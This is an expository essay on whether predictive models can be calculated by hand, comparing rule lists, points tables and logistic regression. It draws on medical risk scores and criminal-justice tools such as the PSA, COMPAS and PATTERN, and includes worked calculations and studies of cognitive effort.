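# Models a person can calculate by hand: simulatability as a test of interpretability, and the comparison of rule lists with logistic regression

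## What does it mean to say that a person can calculate a model?

A predictive model is a procedure that turns facts about a case, such as a patient's age and medical history, into a prediction, such as the chance of a stroke within a year. Machine-learning programs build these models from records of past cases, and many of the models are too large for anyone to follow. Researchers call a model interpretable when people can understand how it arrives at its predictions, but they disagree on what that takes. One demanding answer is that a person should be able to take the inputs and the model and work out the same output in reasonable time. A model's simulatability is the degree to which a person can do this. The strictest version of the test allows pencil and paper but no calculator, and a model that passes it is called hand-calculable.

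This test separates rule lists from logistic regression, two kinds of model that the literature usually groups together. A rule list is a short series of if-then statements, and anyone who can read can work through a short one in their head. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Hardly anyone can do this in their head, because the last step raises the number e (about 2.718) to a power that is almost never a whole number. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes logistic regression as a prototype of the interpretable classifier, though it goes on to dispute the label. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression in its credit models. *Comprehension Is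 a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) uses both decision trees and logistic regressions in its experiments because it considers both "inherently transparent".

### The models in question

A rule list, also called a decision list, is an ordered series of if-then-else rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, fitted one to the passenger records of the *Titanic*, to predict who survived. It has four lines:

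1. Adult men: 21% chance of survival.
2. Otherwise, anyone in third class: 44%.
3. Otherwise, anyone in first class: 96%.
4. Everyone else: 88%.

The order of the lines matters. A man travelling first class stops at line 1 with a 21% chance, so he never reaches the first-class rule, which would give him a higher one. A woman in second class matches none of the earlier lines, so she goes to the last line and gets 88%.

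A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a prediction. It might test whether a patient is over 60 and, if so, whether their blood pressure is high, continuing until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Letham and colleagues point out that one can rewrite any tree as a rule list, and that a rule list is a tree that grows on one side only. Each leaf becomes a rule whose condition combines all the tests on the way to that leaf, so a bushy tree becomes a list with long conditions.

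A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A lender's model might add 1.61 for each missed payment, subtract 0.40 for each year in the same job, and flag the applicant if the total passes 2. Logistic regression is a linear classifier whose sum is the log-odds of the outcome, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. The sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^−z), converts log-odds z back to a probability. Log-odds of 0 become a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 2 become about 0.88. Someone who only wants to know which outcome is more likely can skip the sigmoid, since any positive sum means a probability above one half.

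A scoring system is a linear classifier with few inputs and small whole-number weights, called points, which make it easier for a person to calculate. Doctors use one named CHADS₂ to judge the stroke risk of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It assigns one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. An 80-year-old with diabetes scores 2.

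Researchers often compare how well such models predict using the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the condition above a randomly chosen person who does not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test*, built a nine-line points table that screens for memory impairment from a patient's drawings of a clock face, with an AUC of 0.78.

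### Computable by whom?

Mathematicians already have a notion of computability, and it is of no use here. Alan Turing's version, from 1936, concerns whether a step-by-step procedure could produce an answer at all, given unlimited time and unlimited paper. Every model that runs on a computer passes. That includes the random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, which Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, trained on census data and which came to 273,861 nodes. When Souillard-Mandar and colleagues write that whole-number weights make models "more easily computable", they mean a property that comes in degrees: how much work the model demands of a person with little time and a small memory. (Later researchers carried the word simulatability over to models that nobody could calculate, by testing whether people can predict the output, a procedure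 known as forward simulation.)

*Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey aimed at the insurance industry, defines a model as simulatable if a person can do all its calculations in reasonable time, given the inputs and the parameters. *Training Experimentally Robust and Interpretable Binarized Regression Models Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2021) more exactly requires the computations to be "both simple and small in size". A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. A rule list with 400 lines is too big even though every line is trivial, while a logistic regression with two inputs is tiny but includes a hard step.

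Removing parameters from a model does not always make it possible to calculate by hand. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) treat sparsity (having few non-zero parameters) and simulatability as different ways to make a model interpretable. In logistic regression, sparsity reduces the number of multiplications, but a person still has to calculate the exponential.

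The clinicians who advised Souillard-Mandar and colleagues on their clock test already marked clock drawings with paper systems of 8 to 15 rules on average, each using one or two features. They wanted any new model to need a similarly small number of simple operations, so the researchers allowed their points tables no more than ten inputs. Separately from the amount of calculation, the researchers required that a user be able to see the rationale for a decision and check the inputs by eye.

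Simulatability takes a model's inputs as given, but determining them is sometimes the hard part. The Rouleau system, an existing method for marking clock drawings, has three items and a maximum of ten points, so the score is easy to add up. But the marker must decide whether errors in the placement of the hands are slight or major, and two markers may well decide differently.

### Lipton's three levels

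Many later writers take their vocabulary from Lipton, who noticed that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He divided transparency, or understanding how a model works, into three levels. Simulatability applies to the whole model and requires that a person can contemplate all of it and step through every calculation. Decomposability applies to the parts and requires that each input, parameter and step have a meaning someone can state. For example, a node of a tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure and includes, for example, whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

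Logistic regression does rather well under this scheme, except on simulatability. Each weight can be read as the strength of association between an input and the outcome, and the training of linear models is well understood in theory, with proofs that it reaches a unique solution. Rule lists lack this advantage in training. Letham and colleagues find theirs by a random search that adds, removes and reorders rules over tens of thousands of steps, and they say the *Titanic* list may be one of many that would work. A preference for rule lists over logistic regression therefore has to rest on simulatability rather than on transparency in general.

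Lipton warns against taking the weights at face value. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity, so a person who knows exactly what a weight is may still misinterpret it.

The survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, nests the three levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A bank could publish a three-line rule list but hide the names of its inputs, so that the first line reads "if column 17 exceeds 0.4, refuse". The model would be simulatable, because anyone with the data could calculate the output in seconds, but it would not be decomposable, because nobody outside the bank would know what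 the inputs mean.

### Size of the model, length of the calculation

Lipton suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation behind a single prediction. Lipton illustrates the difference with decision trees, in which the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from the root to any one leaf. If every test has two outcomes and every path has d tests, the tree contains 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, which is 15 nodes for three tests per path and 2,047 for ten. A patient reader could follow ten tests on the page but could not keep 2,047 nodes in mind.

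Linear models have no such gap, because every prediction uses every weight except those whose inputs are zero. With rule lists, the gap depends on the case. The first rule of the *Titanic* list classifies an adult man, but for a woman in second class, a person must check three rules that don't apply before reaching the prediction.

The choice of measure can change which model counts as simplest. Jo and colleagues compare different kinds of model by decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make one prediction. For trees, though, they count every node, including those a given case never visits. On a well-known data set about reoffending, their logistic regression scores 6, a tree with two tests per path scores 7, and a tree with three tests per path scores 15, so the regression is the simplest. If we count only the nodes on a single path, the larger tree scores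 4, for three tests and a leaf, and each test is a yes-or-no question, while the regression requires arithmetic. The path count is the better measure for someone who wants one prediction by hand, though the full count matters more to someone who wants to know what the model would do with everybody.

### Older versions of the idea

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, had much the same two limits in mind when he wrote about the "human window" in the early 1980s. A chess program can play an endgame by using a table of positions too large for any player to memorise, or by combining a few principles with a search too long for any player to carry out. Programs in the human window fall between these extremes and are small enough to remember and quick enough to run in the head.

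In the same period, Ryszard Michalski, who worked on programs that learn descriptions from examples, proposed a "comprehensibility postulate", which holds that what a machine learns should resemble what a human expert might have written about the same things. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote him as saying that the components should be "comprehensible as single 'chunks' of information" and open to direct interpretation in natural language. The word "chunk" comes from the psychologist George Miller. Letham and colleagues also cite his 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory when they argue for short lists. Michalski wanted more than a calculation that people can perform. He wanted every component to make sense in plain language, which is closer to what Lipton later called decomposability.

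The rule list has the same form as the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which were among the first commercially and scientifically successful kinds of artificial intelligence. Their knowledge consisted of if-then statements in something like ordinary language. Letham and colleagues' program gets its rules differently, by using data to select and order them, with a built-in preference for few rules and short conditions. Without such a preference, a system made entirely of plain if-then statements can still have too many of them for a person to work through.

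### Where surveys put logistic regression

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues partly agree. They don't count rule systems with too many rules as simulatable, but they do count the single perceptron, a neural network with one unit (which is a linear classifier). How many rules are too many is a matter of taste. Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition leave room for disagreement over only "several orders of magnitude", but that is a wide range, since three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute of work and nearly seventeen hours.

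On this view, a claim about rule lists and logistic regression means little until someone states the size of each model. Surveys still mostly rate whole families of models, and they disagree about logistic regression.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give the most favourable rating, saying that linear and logistic regression "clearly" meet all three levels of transparency as long as the model stays small and its inputs are understandable. They add that audiences without training may need graphs. Their criteria are uneven. They count a decision tree as simulatable when a person can obtain its prediction unaided and without any mathematical background, but for logistic regression they require only readable inputs with few interactions, not that a person can obtain a prediction. They are more careful about generalised additive models, which replace each weighted input with a curve and then add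 up the curves. They note that the simulatability of these models depends partly on whether there is a link function to convert the sum into the output. They do not raise this point for logistic regression, although the sigmoid does the same job there.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) classifies both logistic regression and trees as transparent models, and calls a tree simulatable if it uses few features and is short enough to memorise. *Explainable AI* (2021) classifies logistic regression as transparent to people who know regression techniques, but as needing explanation after the fact for others. It calls small trees "easily simulatable" without specifying an audience.

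Other authors rate trees and logistic regression differently. Jo and colleagues, whose paper is about fairness and rates models only in passing, give shallow trees "High" simulatability. They call logistic regression "medium" in their text and "Medium-High" in their table, because someone has to calculate the coefficients and put them in context. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark of sixteen methods, classify trees as simulatable and logistic regression as decomposable. They seem to be applying the strict test, since they define a simulatable model as one whose output a human can calculate after inspecting the whole model. But they also classify symbolic regression as simulatable. This method searches for a formula that fits the data, and they allow formulas with exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines. Such a formula is no easier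 to work out by hand than a sigmoid. They seem to favor models that can be written on one line, whatever functions the line contains.

The tightest limit comes from a master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018), which suggests that a person of normal cognition can simulate a linear regression with at most two variables, or a tree with at most two tests per path and four leaves. Honegger bases this on the limits of short-term memory, which pencil and paper would relax. His regression limit is for ordinary linear regression, where the weighted sum is already the answer, so logistic regression could only be harder.

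These writers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Some ask whether the inputs are readable, some whether the audience has the training, and only a few whether a person could produce the number. If the person must produce a probability, even a logistic regression with two inputs fails the strict test. The ratings are also largely untested judgements. Dervovic and colleagues found little research testing whether people can interpret logistic models. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) did have people do the calculations, but it still uses the term "folk hypothesis" for the belief that decision trees and logistic regressions are both more interpretable than neural networks.

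## Why ask for a model that needs no calculator?

People who ask for hand-calculable models mostly have hospitals and courts in mind. Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, suggest that we might want a judge or a doctor to be able to calculate a model "without a calculator", because it would then be easier to explain to a defendant or a patient. They also suggest that doctors may need to memorise it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, add a point about mistakes. Set out in steps, the argument is:

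1. Doctors and judges who act on a prediction should be able to explain it to the patient or defendant.
2. Someone who can work out the prediction unaided can explain it more easily, and may be able to keep the whole model in memory.
3. People make mistakes when they enter data and compute scores, and a mistake is easier to find in a simple model than in a complicated one.
4. For many medical and legal problems, a hand-calculable model predicts about as well as a complicated one.
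5. So where such a model exists, doctors and courts should prefer it to the complicated one.

Rudin and Ustun think the right features for a model depend on the audience, and they allow that for some problems no model has all of them. Premise 2 is plausible, but they assert it without testing it. They support Premise 4, an empirical claim, with examples such as small points tables that predict re-arrest as well as state-of-the-art machine learning does.

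The argument is against complicated models, and logistic regression may not be one of them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) groups logistic regression with rule lists as "much simpler classifiers" that often do as well as neural networks. To prefer the rule list, one must also assume that it matters whether the person has to use a calculator.

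The obvious objection is that everyone now has a calculator. Doctors carry phones, and hospitals and courts have software that does the arithmetic automatically. How strong this objection is depends on why someone wants to calculate the model by hand. They may want to use it where there is no computer, check a score for errors, or contest a decision.

### Use without a computer

The CHADS₂ stroke score is a good example of a model that needs no calculator. A doctor adds up the points and looks up the patient's risk of a stroke within a year in a table of seven numbers. For a score of 2, the risk is 4.0%.

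Rudin and Ustun helped build a similar score for seizures in intensive care, and its name, 2HELPS2B, is a memory aid. The letters stand for an earlier seizure and for findings in a recording of brain activity. Most of these items are worth one point, and the "2B" is a reminder that brief rhythmic discharges are worth two. A score of 1 means an 11.9% risk of a seizure within 24 hours, and a score of 4 means a 73.1% risk.

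But a patient who needs this score is already connected to a computer, which is recording the brain activity. The difficult part is recognising the patterns in the recording, and a neurologist who can do that gains little from also adding up the points. Software could do the addition just as well and would never leave out an item.

In another of Rudin and Ustun's examples, a doctor doesn't need to do the calculation. Their score predicts sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. It gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for at least 40, and subtracts 6 for women. A total above 1 predicts apnoea, so a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 scores 2 and gets a positive result. Anyone could work this out on paper, but Rudin and Ustun chose inputs from the medical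 record partly so that hospitals could screen patients automatically. Their estimate of the savings, at least $4.3 billion a year across the United States, assumes an automated system.

Calculating a score by hand at the bedside still makes sense in a clinic without reliable electricity, but the case for it elsewhere is weak. A doctor who has memorised a score may have a better idea of what to ask, but that benefit comes from knowing the items rather than from adding them up.

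American courts have gone further and treat hand calculation as a risk. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points score that helps judges set conditions for releasing people before trial. It uses nine factors, including age, pending charges and earlier convictions, to score the chance that someone will miss a court date or be arrested again. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes one of the researchers behind it as saying that the weights came from a logistic regression and that the developers adjusted them partly to make scoring easier. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supports courts in using the tool. Its *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), which was still on its website in September 2025, nevertheless states that "Calculating the scores by hand is strictly prohibited" and gives human error as the reason.

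Courts can get free software to calculate the Public Safety Assessment, described in APPR's *PSA Scoring App*. Even Utah State Courts' *A Guide to Manually Calculating a Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018) has the user type the answers into a spreadsheet, which calculates the result.

### Checking a score for errors

The same rules that ban hand scoring make it easy for an outsider to repeat the calculation. Every report to the court must show the person's result on all nine factors and the final scores, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the points for each factor and the tables that convert the totals. The ban applies to staff who produce the official score, so a defence lawyer can still add up the points.

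*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* explains why simulatability matters with the example of a lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learned model. To defend the client properly, the lawyer may want to verify that the score is correct, and then argue about how much it would change if some fact about the client were slightly different.

Software does not remove the need for this check, because the software may be wrong. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* requires courts that build their own scoring program to run it on 200 test cases before they use it. It also warns that a faulty connection to the court's databases can fill in the factors incorrectly, with "dire scoring consequences". Running the same program again would repeat the mistake. A lawyer needs an independent way to calculate the score, although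 a phone would work as well as pencil and paper.

In the best-documented cases, however, the error was in an answer rather than the arithmetic. In July 2017 a San Francisco judge released a 19-year-old man facing a gun charge, following a recommendation based on his PSA score. Five days later a photographer was shot dead, and the man became one of two suspects, both of whom pleaded not guilty. The head of the non-profit that ran the assessments told reporters that staff had apparently entered incorrect data about his time in jail, according to WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017). ABC7 News traced the mistake to the ninth question, which asked whether the man had served an earlier sentence, and reported that he had answered "no". TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* reports that the tool would have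 recommended holding him if the jail term had been included.

The PSA is about as easy to calculate as a risk score can be, but this did not help anyone catch the mistake. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had all seen the scores. Adding up the points again would have given the same wrong total, because the addition was correct. To find the mistake, someone had to compare the answers with the man's criminal record, and reading such records takes skill. The non-profit promised to retrain its staff in the various ways that jail sentences can appear on criminal records.

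A short model does reduce the risk of typing errors, because it has fewer entries to get wrong. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts and prisons use, draws on up to 137 questionnaire items. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the share for 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. The share is about 9% for nine entries and 5% for five. These figures depend only on the number of inputs, so a logistic regression with nine inputs is as safe from typing errors as a points table with nine.

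### Contesting a decision

Advocates of interpretable models often cite the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who went to prison in New York for his part, at 16, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) gives the fullest account. After 26 years in prison, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had a job waiting. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing among its concerns his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

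Rodríguez found the mistake himself. Question 19 on the form asks the evaluator whether the prisoner appears "to have notable disciplinary issues", and his evaluator had ticked "yes". But COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret, so he could not tell whether that answer had affected his score. He asked other prisoners for their results and found one whose answers matched his own except on question 19. Then the prison reassessed another man and changed only that answer from "yes" to "no". The man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

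This evidence persuaded the staff member responsible, who wrote to him in September 2016 that the answer should be changed. Nobody changed it, so Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same high score, and this time he won parole.

On his form, the evaluator gave a wrong answer to a question that asks for an opinion. As far as anyone outside the company knows, the software then calculated the score correctly, so recalculating it from the form would have given the same result. Rudin and Ustun's description of the score as "incorrectly calculated" therefore doesn't quite fit, nor does the account in Rudin's *Scoring Systems* lecture slides, which call the mistake a typographical error.

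Rodríguez did not know the weight COMPAS gave to one question. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (New York Times, 2017), by the same lawyer who wrote the longer account, treats this as the central problem in his case. With a published table of weights, Rodríguez could have shown in a minute what took him months of comparing forms. His case is therefore a strong argument for publishing models, but only a weak one for making them simple enough to calculate by hand. Rudin herself notes that, going by its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if it were not secret.

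It is also unclear how much a correct score would have helped him. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 New York hearings that ended in refusal, and in 85% of them the prisoner had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative, and these scores were separate from the one for prison misconduct, but New York's parole board evidently refuses many people with good scores.

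Published weights also let people object to the model itself. Rudin's slides reproduce a points table that the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing set out in 2013. It gives two points to anyone from Philadelphia or Allegheny County, the same as for two to four earlier arrests, and one point for being male. A defendant can see this and argue that it is unfair. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after COMPAS rated him high risk. He tried to argue that the score had counted his sex against him, but Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed sex.

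The objection about phones has little force here, because people in these disputes disagree about whether an answer is true or whether a factor should count at all. They need to see what each answer contributes to the total. A phone can repeat the calculation, but if it returns only the total, they can't see those contributions.

### Scores in American prisons in 2025 and 2026

A prisoner who can work out her own risk score can see what would lower it. The federal Bureau of Prisons uses a points score called PATTERN to put prisoners into four risk categories, and the category affects whether they can use credits towards earlier release. On the women's scoring sheet, hosted by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, a total of 8 to 38 on the general scale is low risk and 39 to 52 is medium. One completed programme takes off 2 points, and two or three take off 4. A woman with 40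 points and one completed programme can therefore see that finishing another would bring her down to 38, which is low risk if her separate score for violence is low enough too.

Prisoners argue in court about the points they were given. In a 2026 case before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, a man claimed that he would have been low risk without the two points he received for a history of violence. Judges also refer to the public form. In *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland listed the factors and cited the men's scoring sheet.

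But a prisoner who can prove the total is wrong may not find a court willing to correct it. In 2025 a U.S. District Court held that it had no jurisdiction over the Bureau's decision on an individual's PATTERN score, and cited another ruling that had turned away a claim of miscalculation. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), however, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia found a prisoner's challenge ready for consideration. He argued that defects in PATTERN made it impossible for him ever to reach a low score.

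Louisiana's prisoners know less about how their scores are calculated, although more depends on them. Since August 2024, the state has denied parole hearings to prisoners whom a computerised score called TIGER rates as moderate or high risk. In April 2025, ProPublica reported on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who lost his parole hearing this way two months before it was due. "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores," he said. Alexander cannot read or write, so he dictated his answers to another prisoner. A short table of points that someone could read aloud would have been more useful to him than an equation.

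Being able to calculate his score might not have got Alexander a hearing. Most of TIGER's inputs, such as age at first arrest and past parole violations, are facts about a prisoner's history that good behaviour cannot change. If Alexander could calculate his score, he could check it for mistakes. If there were none, he would learn that he could not lower it, and his objection would then be to the law that makes the score decisive.

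### What is left for the ban on calculators

A logistic regression with published coefficients could also provide most of what these prisoners needed. The lender from earlier adds 1.61 for each missed payment and subtracts 0.40 for each year in the same job. Suppose it refuses anyone whose total is above 2. An applicant with three missed payments and five years in the same job scores 4.83 − 2.00 = 2.83, so the lender refuses her. She says that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake. With the calculator on her phone, she can show that without it she scores 3.22 − 2.00 = 1.22 and should be accepted. With a few more keystrokes, she can convert the totals to probabilities of default, which are 94% with the disputed payment and 77% without it.

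The objection is serious, and even researchers who study simulatability partly concede it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* defines simulatability as running a model "independently of a computer", but its participants could type the last step of a logistic regression into a search engine.

Requiring that a model need no calculator is still useful for people who have no device. Most doctors now have a computer at hand, but prisoners often do not. The lawyer who wrote about Rodríguez in Washington Monthly needed weeks to get him on the telephone, and Rodríguez worked on his case by letter and by comparing paper forms. A cheap pocket calculator would make the requirement less useful, though the simplest ones have no key for exponentials.

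A model that needs no calculator also helps when one person has to convince others. If a lawyer tells a parole board that a wrong answer added two points and that the limit is 38, everyone in the room can check the claim as they hear it. The effect of a logistic regression weight on the probability is harder to convey, because it depends on the rest of the case. A weight of 1.61 raises a probability of 50% to 83%, but 90% only to 98%. A printed table could convert each possible total into a probability, but this is practical only if there are few possible totals, which in effect means replacing the weights with small whole numbers.

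Finally, a judge can't be expected to work through 137 inputs on paper, so a designer who takes the ban seriously has to leave most of them out, and fewer inputs mean fewer wrong answers. A limit on the number of inputs would have the same effect without ruling out logistic regression.

None of these benefits requires anyone to do routine scoring by hand, and APPR has good reason to forbid it, since people make mistakes in addition. Requiring a model that needs no calculator makes more sense as a test of the model's design. Software would produce the official score, and a person could reproduce it on paper when someone disputes it. The PSA already works this way. A lawyer with a phone can calculate a published logistic regression, so publishing a secret model helps the lawyer much more than converting a published regression to a points table.

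## How much work is each kind of model by hand?

A rule list, a points table and a logistic regression can each predict whether a man will be arrested again. The example here is a man of 22 with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance (a town's or county's own by-law). The three models below predict different outcomes over different periods, and one of them is invented, so we can compare how much work they take but not how good their answers are.

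### One man, three models

The rule list comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their program, CORELS, searches for the best short list for a given set of records. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years:

1. Men aged 18 to 20: yes.
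2. Otherwise, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: yes.
3. Otherwise, anyone with more than three prior offences: yes.
4. Everyone else: no.

The man is too old for line 1, so we don't need to check his sex. Line 2 requires an age of 21 to 23, which he meets, and two or three priors. If we count his arrests as priors, he has three, so the prediction is yes and we don't need to check line 3.

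Rudin and Ustun print a points table for the chance that a prisoner will be arrested within three years of release. A method called RiskSLIM chose the items and the points. Suppose the man is 22 when he leaves prison:

| Item | Points | This man |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 | 0 |
| Prior arrest for a local ordinance offence | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 | 1 |
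| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

A row of six numbers under the table converts the total into a risk. A total of 1 means 50.0%, and this man's total of 2 means 73.1%.

The logistic regression is made up for this comparison and describes no real population:

log-odds = 0.63 − 0.047 × age + 0.21 × prior arrests + 0.38 if male

For this man, 0.047 × 22 is 1.034 and 0.21 × 3 is 0.63, so the log-odds are 0.63 − 1.034 + 0.63 + 0.38 = 0.606. The sigmoid function then gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.606) = 1/1.5455 = 0.647.

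The calculation up to 0.606 is school arithmetic with awkward decimals. The last step is much harder. A person without a calculator could use the series e^−z = 1 − z + z²/2 − z³/6 + z⁴/24 − …, but would need the terms up to the fourth power to get 0.647 correct to three decimal places. That takes three long multiplications, three divisions and some addition, then one more long division.

When the log-odds are close to zero, the sigmoid curve is nearly a straight line with a slope of one quarter, so dividing the log-odds by four and adding one half approximates the probability. For this man, that gives 0.6515, which is less than half a percentage point too high. The error soon grows as the log-odds move away from zero. For log-odds of 2, the shortcut gives 100%, when the right answer is 88%.

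The points table is a small logistic regression with the sigmoid already calculated for all six possible totals. The log-odds are the total minus 1, and the risk is the sigmoid of the log-odds. For example, a total of 2 means log-odds of 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 73.1%.

### When the sigmoid can be skipped

Often the person doing the calculation doesn't need the last step either. Suppose they only want to know whether the model predicts yes or no, and yes means a probability above 0.5. Writing z for the log-odds, the condition is

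1/(1 + e^−z) > 1/2.

Both sides are positive, so this is the same as 1 + e^−z < 2, or e^−z < 1, which is true exactly when z is above 0. The answer is therefore yes whenever the sum is positive. This man's sum is 0.606, so his answer is yes.

The same reasoning works for any other fixed threshold. A probability is above t exactly when the log-odds are above ln(t/(1−t)), and a designer can calculate that number once and print it next to the formula. For a threshold of 0.7 it is 0.847, so the man would fall below it. The lender in the earlier example, who refused anyone with a total above 2, was in effect using a threshold of 0.88 without calculating a probability.

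The exponential is an obstacle only for someone who wants the probability itself, such as a doctor telling a patient their risk, and not for a clerk sorting cases into two piles. People arguing about whether logistic regression is simulatable can easily miss this distinction because they seldom say which output they mean.

Someone who needs only the sign can also round 0.047 to 0.05, which makes the age term 1.1, a figure most people can work out in their head. The sum is then 0.63 − 1.1 + 0.63 + 0.38 = 0.54. Rounding up made the subtracted term too big, so the true sum must be larger than 0.54, and the answer is yes. This fails in close cases. If the same man had no prior arrests, the rounded sum would be −0.09, and since the true sum is a little higher, it could fall on either side of zero. Whoever is calculating would have to do the full multiplication to find out that it is −0.024.

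### Counting the steps

Psychologists who study decisions compare procedures as different as these by breaking each one down into elementary information processes, which are small mental operations such as reading a number, comparing two numbers, adding or multiplying. They measure the effort a procedure takes by counting its operations and giving slow operations more weight.

In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) measured how long each operation takes. They taught seven adults six strategies for choosing between job candidates. One strategy, weighted adding, is a linear model worked out by a person. The participant multiplies each of a candidate's ratings by an importance weight, adds up the results and picks the candidate with the highest total. Another, elimination by aspects, is closer to a rule list. The participant starts with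 the most important quality, drops every candidate below a cutoff, and goes on to the next quality until one candidate is left. Participants could see a rating only by pointing a mouse at it, and had to view the ratings in the prescribed order, so the researchers knew which operations each decision had required.

The total times gave estimates of 1.19 seconds for reading an item (including moving the mouse), 0.84 for an addition, 2.23 for a multiplication and 1.80 for eliminating a candidate or a quality. The estimate for comparing two numbers was 0.09 seconds, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Strategies with many comparisons also had many eliminations, so the times for those two operations are hard to estimate separately.

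Counting operations in this way explained 84% of the variation in response times, while counting only the items read explained 75%. The effort therefore depends mostly on how much there is to read, but also on the kind of operation. With six candidates and four qualities, weighted adding took 154.5 seconds on average and elimination by aspects took 31.0 seconds.

The participants multiplied single digits, such as 6 × 4, but the invented regression requires 0.047 × 22, which on paper takes four single-digit multiplications plus some carrying. To apply the participants' times to the three models, the table below therefore counts every single-digit operation, including carries but leaving out zeros. It counts one read for each condition or number on the page, and one for each fact about the man when it first comes up. A line that doesn't apply counts as an elimination.

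| | Rule list | Points table | Logistic regression (yes or no only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Comparisons | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Eliminations | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Additions and subtractions | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Multiplications | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Estimated time | 8 seconds | 20 seconds | 32 seconds |

These times are rough because they come from seven people doing a different task and exclude writing time, which would mostly add to the regression's total. I would trust the order of the times more than the exact seconds.

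The order is also less surprising than it looks, since the rule list asks for the least reading and no arithmetic at all.

A quick procedure can still be error-prone. In Bettman and colleagues' study, elimination by aspects accounted for 32% of the trials with mistakes and weighted adding for 27%, although each was only one of six strategies.

### What a person has to keep in mind

Someone who does the calculation in their head must also remember the intermediate results. Working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, is very limited. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it back. They managed about nine binary digits, or about five one-syllable words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, so Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of familiar units, which he called chunks,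 and hardly depends on how much information each one contains.

Practice can make the chunks bigger. Miller describes a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who drilled himself in translating groups of binary digits into single numbers until he could repeat about 40 digits without a mistake. Volunteers who had studied the same trick for only five or ten minutes gained less than expected. Miller reasoned that unless the translation is almost automatic, a person loses part of the next group while trying to remember the last one. Working with information therefore seems to make it harder to remember.

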